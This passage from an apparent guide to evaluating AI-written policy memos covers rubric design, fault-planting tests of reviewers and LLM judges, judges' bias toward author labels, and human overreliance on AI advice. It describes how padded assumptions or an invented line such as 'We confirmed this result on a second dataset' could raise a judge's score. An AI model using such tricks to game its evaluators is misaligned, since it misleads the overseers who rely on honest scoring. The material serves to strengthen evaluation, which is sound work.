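Unlike "maybe", "cannot tell" is for cases that more information would settle. Without this option, reviewers would have to mark the memo's 12% figure as unsupported because its source is missing, even though the figure may turn out to be well supported. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues omit the option and fail any item that a brief doesn't clearly meet. This keeps the scoring simple, but it gives an unchecked claim the same score as a refuted one.

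Sharma and colleagues use a different middle option, partial credit. It suits a source that supports the 12% figure for only some participants, but reviewers have to agree on what counts as partial.

In all eight items, "yes" is the good answer. In the military rubrics, a pass on an item about a mistake meant that the brief contained the mistake. The planners agreed less on those items, and their notes suggest that the reversed meaning was a cause. The researchers also found 13 such items worded the wrong way round and had to correct them.

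### Rewarding disclosure for its own sake

Suppose the official tells the model that reviewers will score transparency. The new memo attributes the 12% to "labour-market research" and lists twelve assumptions, including that the council will continue to exist, that participants can legally work and that prices will stay in dollars. It looks more transparent than the old one, and a reviewer using the single question might give it a 4. But all eight marks stay the same, because "labour-market research" doesn't identify a document and none of the twelve assumptions concerns dropouts, the comparison group or how long the gain lasts.

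Suppose the model writes this instead: "Extend the scheme only if an evaluation shows that everyone who starts the course, including those who leave early, earns at least 8% more than similar people for three years. Otherwise, let it end. This memo has no source for the 12%."

| | Original memo | Memo with twelve harmless assumptions | Conditional memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question, 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 4 |
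| Disclosure items met, of 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Support items met, of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The padded memo and the conditional memo could get the same score on the single question, though only the conditional one helps the official. The separate count for support also matters, because the conditional memo fully discloses its basis but the council still has no evidence that the scheme works.

The rubric's author should identify the decisive assumptions before seeing the memo, by supposing each candidate false in turn and checking whether the conclusion would change. No item should give credit for the number of assumptions listed. Like ODNI's directive, the rubric should also require the memo to explain what follows if each assumption is wrong. That explanation should be specific, because a model can add "results may vary" to any memo but has to analyze the case to find that the advice fails below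 8%.

A rubric could also deduct points for padding. Akyürek and colleagues allow negative criteria for irrelevant content, such as a discussion of a section of the US tax code unrelated to the question. Deducting points seems risky for assumptions, because ones that look harmless sometimes turn out to be decisive. It's safer to give padding no credit than to penalize it.

The rubric's author will also miss some assumptions, as studies of AI analysts' choices have shown. One open item can allow for this: "Does the memo identify a decisive assumption that isn't on this form?" The reviewer should apply the same test before marking "yes".

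### Totals, profiles and fatal faults

Suppose a memo meets seven of the eight items, but its source reports a gain of 2% instead of 12%. The memo scores 88%, although the scheme would take 12 years to repay its cost. A profile, which shows each result separately, would reveal the failure. But van Gelder expects managers to be tempted to reduce a profile to one number, so the author of a rubric should decide how the marks combine before someone simply adds them up.

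Adding up points makes every criterion optional, so a report with terrible logic can still score well if it does everything else well. Weights reduce the problem, but somebody has to choose them, and the right weights depend on the decision. Multiplying the scores would give zero to a report with no logic, but also to one with no charts, since ODNI's scale also rates visual information. A rubric can instead set a minimum for the criteria that matter, such as at least "good" for logic.

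Weights can also fail to do what their labels promise. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give requirements 9, 5 or 2 points by importance and deduct 5 or 9 points for a mistake. They define the worst category as "a wrong move partial credit must not offset". The score is:

$$S = \frac{\text{points for requirements met} - \text{points for mistakes made}}{\text{points available}}$$

In their small worked example, a brief meets three requirements worth 16 points and makes one critical mistake, which cuts its score from 1 to 0.44. But the real rubrics average about 720 available points, so a critical mistake lowers the score by 9/720, or about 0.01, and meeting one more top-rated requirement cancels it. The researchers also report the number of critical mistakes in each brief, which is a better safeguard than the weights.

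The weights made little difference to the comparison of models, because a plain count of correct items ranked the 20 models in almost the same order. They matter more when a council is deciding about one memo.

*ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten of its 30 criteria. This excludes thin answers, but any ten criteria are enough, so an answer could pass without meeting the most important one. Sharma and colleagues label some criteria as mandatory for an adequate answer and the rest as optional, which is closer to what the council needs.

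Microsoft's *Define good output quality* has reviewers check grounding first. In its example, an AI summary of a meeting reports a discussion about delaying a launch as a decision and assigns a task to Alex, whose name isn't in the notes. The reviewer should stop there, even if the summary looks useful. Presenting assumptions as facts is also a grounding failure under this guidance, so the council's memo would fail.

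If such a gate applied to every sentence, an otherwise sound memo would fail over an unsupported remark about interview practice. The council could limit the gate to the three support items, which all concern decisive claims, and report the result for each disclosure item separately. A "no" on any support item would fail the memo, and a "cannot tell" would leave the verdict open until somebody had checked.

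A gate also gives one reviewer's mark a lot of influence. Marcoci and colleagues compared a simple sum with a rule that set a minimum for each criterion. With three trained raters per report, reliability was 0.61 for the sum and 0.49 for the rule. With untrained raters, it was 0.29 for the sum and about zero for the rule. A likely reason is that one harsh mark can lower the whole verdict under the minimum rule but has less effect on a sum. With two trained raters per report, the rule did slightly better, so the difference could be chance. It still makes sense to use the clearest items for a gate and have a second person mark them independently.

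### Assumptions in the answer key and the rubric

Some evaluators compare a model's answer with a reference answer that a person wrote, but reference answers can contain unstated assumptions too. *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* (Onderková and Dušek) examines a collection of human-written statements about tables. One statement is that the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two different cars. The table lists three: a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M. The statement is true only if the two Alfa Romeos count as one car, so a model that answered "three" could lose a point for a reasonable reading of the table.

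Their software translates each statement into a logical query and runs it on the table, which confirms about 80% of the statements. The researchers examined 20 of the cases it flagged as possibly missing an assumption. Ten were faulty queries, six were errors in the reference statements and four were real missing assumptions, such as that years BCE count backwards. This is early work, and 20 cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But the reference was wrong or incomplete in half of them, which is a good reason to check the answer key when a model seems wrong.

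The council could make the same mistake. Suppose its analyst writes a reference memo that counts everyone who starts the course and puts repayment at three years and four months. A model's memo that gives two years "for people who finish" would look wrong beside it, although both are correct. The reference should state whom it counts, and reviewers should accept other answers that are correct under the assumptions they state.

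A rubric's criteria and weights are also choices. *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical test, criticises HealthBench because its physicians wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale for ranking one above another. *GAPS* takes its own criteria from published medical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace but also means adopting the guidelines' assumptions about patients and priorities.

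Some assumptions are about the user. Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, give the example of two people who want a summary of the same patient's history. One is looking for chronic conditions and the other for signs that a new treatment could cause harm. A rubric written for one could approve a summary that is dangerous for the other. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that tests before use can reveal problems but can't establish that an output suits a particular person's purpose.

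The eight items for the memo have the same limitation, because they all follow the council's rule that participants' extra pay counts as repayment. A reviewer could give credit for questioning this only under the open item, and might not give it even there if they took the rule as fixed. The form should therefore state the rule and the purpose it serves, so that anyone with a different purpose can see that they need different items.

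The council can also test the form on a memo by an experienced official whose judgment it trusts. If the memo fails an item, the reviewers should ask the official why before marking the memo down, because the item may be flawed.

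## Testing human reviewers and automated judges

A well-designed form can help reviewers agree, but two reviewers who treat any footnote as proof will both approve a memo whose footnote doesn't lead to a source. The council can measure reviewers' accuracy, meaning how often their verdicts are right, only by using memos whose faults it already knows.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if most of them miss the same errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six automated judges on the work of AI agents that read patient records and order drugs and tests. When an agent misreported a clinical value, the judges caught the error 49% of the time on average. A majority vote caught it only 35% of the time, because the judges that missed it outvoted those that caught it.

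### Planting faults

A planted fault is a known defect that a tester puts into an answer to see whether reviewers find it. Suppose the council has a sound memo that cites an evaluation and reports a 12% gain in each of three years. It also has a sound memo advising against another scheme, which brings the same gain but costs $12,000 a place. The tester could make three faulty copies:

- Remove a source: delete the citation of the evaluation and keep the 12%.
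- Insert a false premise: change the $12,000 to $6,000, and adjust the repayment time and the advice to match.
- Break an inference: change "in each of three years" to "in the first year", and leave the conclusion about two-year repayment as it was.

The rest of the test takes six steps.

1. Check that the starting answers are sound. If one contains a real error, a reviewer who spots it will seem to have raised a false alarm. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy.
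2. Plant one fault in each copy, record where it is, and keep the prose equally polished. A gap in the footnote numbering would give away a missing source.
3. Ask a second person to confirm that the fault is there and that nothing else went wrong. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test that relied on a model to write the wrong answers. Its results turned out not to be real, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the text themselves.
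4. Make harmless changes to some sound answers, so that reviewers can't treat any sign of editing as a fault. Ghafouri reordered data fields and added a zero to the end of a decimal.
5. Mix the faulty and sound answers in random order. Show each reviewer only one version of each memo, with the sources and time they would normally have.
6. Count a detection only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. Count a false alarm when they flag a sound answer.

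Omissions are especially hard to plant because good documents repeat important facts. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a reviewer sees 20 faulty memos and 20 sound ones, and flags 14 of the faulty ones and six of the sound ones. The detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Half of the test memos were faulty, so 14 of the 20 flags were right. If only 10% of the council's real memos are faulty, the share is much lower:

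$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.07}{0.34} \approx 21\%$$

Among 1,000 real memos, the reviewer would flag 70 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones. The flags are still informative, since a flagged memo is about twice as likely to be faulty as an average one. Of the 660 unflagged memos, 30 (4.5%) would be faulty.

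Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every fault. Catching every fault without changing the false-alarm rate would make 27% of flags correct. Keeping the current detection rate but cutting false alarms to 5% of sound memos would make 61% of flags correct.

Forty memos give only a rough estimate, though. Within the margin of error, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%, and the false alarm rate from 15% to 52%. Taking the extremes of both ranges, the share of flags that are correct could be as low as 9% or as high as 40%.

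A judge's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one small automated judge caught at least 94% of the planted faults in each of four categories, but also flagged every sound case. Even a good judge's flags are often wrong when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the best judge's flags would be right if 5% of cases were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were faulty.

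### How well people do

Expert reviewers miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found about three of the nine errors or fewer. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

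Some reviewers may have stopped after finding an error serious enough to reject the paper, so the averages could understate what they were able to find. That doesn't explain the reviewers who found nothing. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes another test, in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that an invented paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results, the same kind of fault as the memo's broken inference.

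### Why use an automated judge

Automated judges are fast and cheap. *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. The judge's agreement with the physicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three commercial models produced 10,944 scores for about $36, or a third of a cent each.

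At that price, a judge can read every answer instead of a sample. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* estimates that testing four models on 40 medical cases produces 1,600 to 2,000 pages, and that reviewers would need expertise in three specialties to assess them.

Judges can be fairly consistent. When Ghafouri repeated a tenth of the judgments, 93.4% of the verdicts stayed the same. Consistency makes it easier to compare two versions of a system, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake on every memo.

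### What automated judges miss

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents REFLECT, the broadest test of automated judges on research work. Each of its 472 pairs contains an original piece of a research agent's work and a copy with one planted fault. A language model made the edits, which had to be small, plausible and confined to one place. Two trained annotators checked them. One edit swapped two neighbouring citation numbers, and another changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound.

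The judges scored each version separately and succeeded if they scored the original higher. The table shows how often three of the 14 judges succeeded for all 17 fault types.

| Where the fault is | What is wrong | Pairs | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Shallow reflection on earlier results | 40 | 58% | 30% | 15% |
| Reasoning | Searches that repeat without progress | 29 | 48% | 38% | 21% |
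| Reasoning | Omitted or fabricated evidence | 71 | 38% | 20% | 21% |
| Tool use | Wrong tool | 11 | 36% | 64% | 82% |
| Tool use | Dropped constraint, wrong search value or irrelevant result | 67 | 28% | 60% | 49% |
| Tool use | Wrong source for a claim, or a claim found in no source | 54 | 24% | 46% | 52% |
| Report | Incomplete coverage or drift off the topic | 58 | 43% | 40% | 29% |
| Report | Bad citation, missing evidence or fabrication | 83 | 43% | 52% | 37% |
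| Report | Poor expression | 30 | 43% | 43% | 27% |
| Report | Incoherence | 29 | 66% | 55% | 48% |

The best overall results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. The judges' rankings varied by type of fault. GPT-OSS-120B was the best of the 14 judges on reasoning, but caught only about a quarter of the claims with a wrong or missing source.

A tie counts as a miss, so these results don't mean that the judges did worse than chance. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning faults, almost certainly because it gave most pairs equal scores. Scales from 1 to 5 leave little room to register one wrong word in a long report, and some faults were minor. In one pair, the only difference was "admit" instead of "admits", and a sensible reader might give both versions the same score. REFLECT therefore shows that a judge's overall score is a poor way to detect faults, but the judge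 might still find many of them if asked to look.

Scoring one passage at a time raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reports from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. The 14 judges date from before the summer of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The evidence a judge sees can matter more than the scoring method. Ghafouri measured discrimination, the share of faulty cases that a judge flags minus the share of sound ones. The reviewer who flagged 14 faulty memos and six sound ones would score 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of sound cases and could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged. When they also saw the agent's actions and what the records system returned, they flagged 7% of sound cases. With the full record, which also included the agent's reasoning, discrimination was 0.75.

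That reasoning didn't improve results overall, and it cut detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. The council should therefore give a judge the evaluation and the contract, and probably leave out the model's explanation of its memo. The judge's comments are also worth reading, because in nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts on faulty cases that Ghafouri examined, the judge had noted that a value contradicted the record but passed the case anyway.

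Judges are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of a judge compare clinical notes with transcripts. The judges scored a flawed note below the sound version of the same note 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%). Changing the wording of the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem.

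The judge did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With a single prompt for both steps, it caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound ones. A more elaborate system caught 24.6%, with false alarms on 2.7%. Both still missed most omissions, but the result favours narrow rubric items that give a judge something to look for, such as "Does the gain include people who left early?", over broad ones like "Is anything missing?"

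Ordinary software is better than an automated judge at finding faults that a fixed rule can define. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker found all 553 planted faults in research claims, while two versions of an automated judge given the same evidence found 62% and 58%. None of the methods raised a false alarm on 19 sound cases. In *EngTrace* (2025), however, rule-based checks found none of 60 planted errors that misstated an engineering rule or formula without changing a digit. Four automated judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

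### When the judge sees an author's name

A judge's score should depend on the text, so changing only the author's name is a good test. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no author named and nine times with different authors, for 192,000 ratings in all.

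Average agreement was above 90% when no author was named. All four models gave lower ratings when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". The ratings from DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, fell the most, by about six points. It rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the government's position.

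These ratings measured agreement with opinions, often on sensitive subjects, so they don't show how much a name would affect the rating of a memo about job training. Popov's experiment is closer to that case. Three models from 2026 scored four ordinary documents for writing quality on a scale of 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude".

The average effects were small. When a document carried an AI model's name instead of a human name or no name, GPT-6.1 Sol scored it 0.09 points lower on average, Gemini 4 Argon scored it 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.12 points higher. But effects on individual documents were larger and went in opposite directions. Sonnet gave one document 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, and gave another 0.56 points less. All the scores were between 2.5 and 6.8, so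 shifts of this size could change a ranking.

The effect also depended on how the judge received the document. In Popov's test, the filename was part of the prompt, and for one document Claude's name raised Sonnet's average score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up with uploaded files, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

An author's name can raise or lower a judge's score, so the council can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges scored identical content 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled as their own. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, however, three of the four models agreed less with statements attributed to them.

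A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal that a label influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels such as "expert" and "human" changed verdicts, but that the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. Warning the judge may not help either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a related problem, the influence of an earlier score shown to the judge. In the one case where the researchers tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that influence.

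It is safer to remove the memo's author, filename and earlier scores before the judge sees it. The names of the memo's sources should stay, because it matters whether the 12% comes from an independent evaluator or the training provider.

### Presentation and statistical rigour

People and automated judges can also value different things in the same report. For *DSArena* (2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues built a website where people submit their own data and a question, receive analyses from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers then gave three automated judges 500 pairs of these analyses.

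Each judge chose the same report as the user in 66% or 67% of cases. Choosing at random would match the user half the time, so this agreement is modest. The table shows how often people and judges picked the report with more of each feature.

| Feature | Chosen by people | Chosen by judges, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More uses of software tools | 60.6% | 67.9% |
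| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

In their explanations, the judges emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions. In one case, two judges praised a report for not treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of no difference, but the user preferred the other report, which had better charts.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges did so in 68% to 78%. The comparison favours the judges because they also decided which report was more correct, and a judge will tend to vote for the report it considers correct. With only 37 pairs, the 40.5% is also compatible with an even split. The result is therefore weak evidence that figures distract people from errors.

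A judge that prefers reports that mention validation may not be able to tell whether the validation was done. A tester could check by adding a false sentence, such as "We confirmed this result on a second dataset", to a sound report. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding the appearance of rigour, as a person might reward an attractive chart.

### Validating a judge one criterion at a time

Before relying on a judge, the council should compare its marks with people's marks on memos like the ones it will assess.

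1. Collect real memos. If few of them are faulty, add some with planted faults and report those results separately.
2. Have at least two people mark each criterion without seeing the judge's marks, then settle their differences. Where more than one mark is reasonable, record all of them.
3. Use some of the memos to improve the judge's instructions, and keep the rest for the final test.
4. For each criterion, calculate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, and check whether its scores tend to be too high or too low. Compare its agreement with people to their agreement with one another.
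5. Repeat some memos with a different author's name. If the judge compares two memos, repeat the comparison in the opposite order.

Suppose people and a judge mark 100 memos on three criteria.

| Criterion | Agreement | Failing memos that the judge caught | Passing memos that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo shows where its main figure comes from | 98% | 39 of 40 | 1 of 60 |
| The calculation is right | 96% | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 |
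| The source supports the figure | 70% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 70 |

Overall agreement is 88%, but the judge missed 24 of the 30 memos whose source didn't support the figure, so it isn't good enough to replace a reviewer. The council could use the judge to send back memos that don't identify a source, and have a person read the sources in the rest. A spreadsheet could check the calculations.

Real judges can be just as uneven. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six models with experts on German hospital documents. On summaries of nursing records, every judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was above 0.9 for comprehensibility and organisation, but between 0.45 and 0.68 for accuracy and between 0.51 and 0.71 for citations. A hospital that validated a judge on organisation would learn little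 about whether the judge could check facts.

A judge can also be biased despite high agreement. The judge that Pakull and colleagues examined most closely rated the organisation of nursing summaries about half a point too high on average. Across two sets of documents, replacing the experts with that judge would have changed 57% of the scores. When the researchers swapped the order of two discharge summaries being compared, the six judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases.

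More detailed instructions don't necessarily fix such problems. Adding explicit rules for each criterion increased every model's scoring errors, while adding worked examples significantly reduced them for three models. When models were asked to find errors in letters to patients, worked examples raised one model's detection rate by 17 percentage points and lowered another's by 15.

An automated judge can be reliable on a single narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that its judge agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852) when sorting answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. Zhang and Coston used a judge to answer a specific question about each piece of code, and it agreed with a researcher almost every time.

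The council can reasonably rely on a judge for one criterion if the judge has all the evidence that the criterion requires, agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, and rarely misses faults planted to test that criterion. It should then use only the judge's mark for that criterion and ignore its overall score. If the model, the instructions or the type of memo changes, the council should run the test again.

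## How stated assumptions change reviewers' judgement

A stated assumption is easier for a reviewer to check, but stating it can also make a weak answer more convincing. Suppose the council's memo counts only the people who finish the course. Several kinds of statement could be relevant to that choice.

| What somebody states | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's context | The council pays for everyone who starts the course and wants the extra pay to cover the cost within three years. |
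| The answer's sources and reasons | An evaluation of 400 participants found a 12% gain, so each place repays its cost in two years. |
| A case for one assumption | Counting only people who finish is fairest, because those who leave early never got the full training. |
| A neutral list of assumptions | This memo counts only people who finish. Counting everyone who starts would put repayment at three years and four months. |

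Researchers have tested how context, sources and reasons, and one-sided cases affect reviewers' judgement. The results differ a lot, and none of the experiments tests a neutral list of assumptions by itself.

### Telling reviewers who is asking

A request is underspecified if it omits facts about the user or purpose that a good answer depends on. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness might suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure, and an evaluator who doesn't know who asked has to guess whether the reply suits them.

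The researchers took 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test language models. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) classified each query by whether it needed more context, and all three classified 1,881 of them, or 53%, as needing it. The models also generated the missing context as follow-up questions with several possible answers. For a query about a five-day holiday in Switzerland, the questions covered the budget, the preferred activities and who else was travelling. Queries had about nine questions each on average. GPT-4o then selected one answer to each question so that the answers together described one consistent, invented user.

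When 251 people checked the context for 154 of the queries, they considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important, so about a quarter of the context was probably unnecessary.

Malaviya and colleagues had evaluators compare answers from pairs of models in three settings:

- Nobody saw the context. This is how most tests of language models work.
- Only the evaluators saw it. The models had answered the bare query.
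- The models saw it before answering, and the evaluators saw it too.

Evaluation is context-aware in the last two settings, where evaluators see the context. Three people compared answers to each of 100 queries for three pairs of models in all three settings, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five automated judges also compared each pair of answers. The table gives the average share of evaluators who sided with the majority.

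| Models compared | People: no context | People: evaluators see it | People: models see it too | Judges: no context | Judges: evaluators see it | Judges: models see it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 76% | 68% | 78% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 71% | 75% | 64% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% | 74% | 74% | 73% | 81% | 76% |

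Agreement rose in every row. All six increases were statistically significant for the automated judges. The only significant increase among people was the rise of almost nine points for Claude and Llama when the models saw the context too.

These percentages overstate agreement because much of it could occur by chance. Three people who picked one of two answers at random would average 75%, or about 69% if each of them declared a tie one time in ten. Five judges choosing at random would also average about 69%. So without context, both people and judges agreed roughly as often as chance would predict. One reason is that Malaviya and colleagues paired models that were next to each other in a public ranking, so the two answers were often similar in quality.

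Context helped most when one answer met more of the user's stated needs than the other. In those cases, human agreement was between 77% and 83%.

Some of the improvement may come from working through a checklist, though, rather than from the context itself. People who saw the context had to mark whether each answer met each stated need before they gave an overall preference, while people without it gave only the preference. The council can't easily separate the two effects either, since a form that lists the facts of the decision will tend to prompt reviewers to check them one by one.

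### Context and rankings

Context also changed which model won more often. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons the first model won minus the percentage the second won, so a negative figure means the second model won more often.

| First model against second | People: no context | People: evaluators see it | People: models see it too | Judges: no context | Judges: evaluators see it | Judges: models see it too |
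|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | −9 | −10 | +20 | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | +21 | +9 | +31 | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | −15 | −13 | +15 | +16 | −6 | +28 |

When human evaluators judged the original answers with the context beside them, the lead did not change in any of the three model pairs. It changed in two pairs after the models had seen the context and written new answers. For automated judges, seeing the context was enough to reverse the lead in two pairs and turn a tie into a lead for Llama.

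A reviewer usually receives a memo after the model has written it, so the setting where only evaluators see the context is the closest to the council's situation. The human results in that setting are modest, and they suggest that the council would gain more by giving its three-year rule and dropout policy to the model before it writes the memo than to the reviewer afterwards. But each human result is based on fewer than 100 queries, because Malaviya and colleagues left out those without a majority, and a shift of ten points could be due to chance.

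Evaluators also explained their choices in their own words. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about surface features, such as style, tone and length, and those about content, such as relevance and correctness. With context, the share of explanations about surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. This change is small, and part of it may come from the procedure itself. Evaluators who have just checked nine of the user's needs will naturally mention them, and "meets the user's needs" counts as content.

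An answer written without context can still favour some users over others. When Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different people, the answers seemed to best suit users who were Western, fairly well-off and young or middle-aged. This evidence is weak because the correlation between Gemini's ratings and people's ranged from 0.28 for income to 0.65 for age. If the finding holds, reviewers who resemble those users are poorly placed to notice that the answers assume a user like them.

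The models in this experiment date from 2024 and are now old. Newer judges may agree more even without the context, and newer models may ask about the missing facts or guess them better. The human results are probably less outdated, although people were comparing old models' answers. The experiment also couldn't show whether context made anyone's verdict more accurate, because open-ended requests like these have no answer key.

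### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. To measure any of these, researchers need questions with known answers.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, and changed their answer in only three of the 47 cases.

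In the main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies in advance with real AI products. A reply could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Every participant saw each format once with a right answer and once with a deliberately wrong one.

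Let $a_r$ be how often people agree with the assistant when it is right, and $a_w$ how often they agree when it is wrong. If the assistant is right in a share $q$ of cases and there are only two possible answers, then:

$$\text{share of people's answers that are correct} = q \times a_r + (1-q) \times (1-a_w)$$

In the experiment, $q$ was one half. The last column of the table gives estimates for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, assuming people's rates of agreement stay the same.

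| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Correct overall, assistant right half the time | Correct overall, assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

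Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, though Kim and colleagues don't report a significant effect of sources on right answers alone. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer that already had sources brought agreement back up from 68% to 77%.

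The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. With Theta, people gave the most correct answers when they saw sources alone. By the formula, they would do better with sources and an explanation once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time, because they would then make more mistakes by rejecting right answers. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a set where half the advice is wrong could therefore choose the wrong format for a more accurate model.

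The share of correct answers is also a poor measure of judgement by itself. Someone who accepted every answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time would be correct 90% of the time and beat all four groups. The difference column comes closer to measuring judgement, because it is zero for anyone who accepts or rejects advice regardless of whether it is right. It never rose above about five points, so no format made people good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, which explains why Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones when shown on their own.

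Reviewers can also agree with a memo without relying on it. If a reviewer already wanted to extend the scheme, their agreement with a memo that recommends extending it is little evidence that the memo influenced them. Asking reviewers for a provisional verdict before they read the advice, and recording whether they change it, would distinguish the memo's influence from views they already held. The Theta experiment didn't do this, but random assignment still makes the comparison between formats fair.

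### Contradictions and unopened links

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One wrong reply to the Brazil question answered "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions came from only three questions, and the researchers didn't plant them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. The replies were under 180 words, and a contradiction between pages 2 and 30 of a report would be much harder to notice.

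About seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer even when a contradiction was visible, so an explanation that exposes a mistake helps only if the reader does the division.

Sources had a similar limit. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may have clicked more often. Theta's links were also better than many real ones, because they all led to existing, relevant pages that tended to be accurate.

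Sources also affected people who didn't open them. In comments after the experiment, some participants wrote that the presence of links made an answer more credible, much as the Portuguese evaluators treated the number of references as a sign of quality. Average confidence after a wrong answer rose from 4.92 out of 7 with nothing attached to 5.43 with sources and 5.61 with sources and an explanation.

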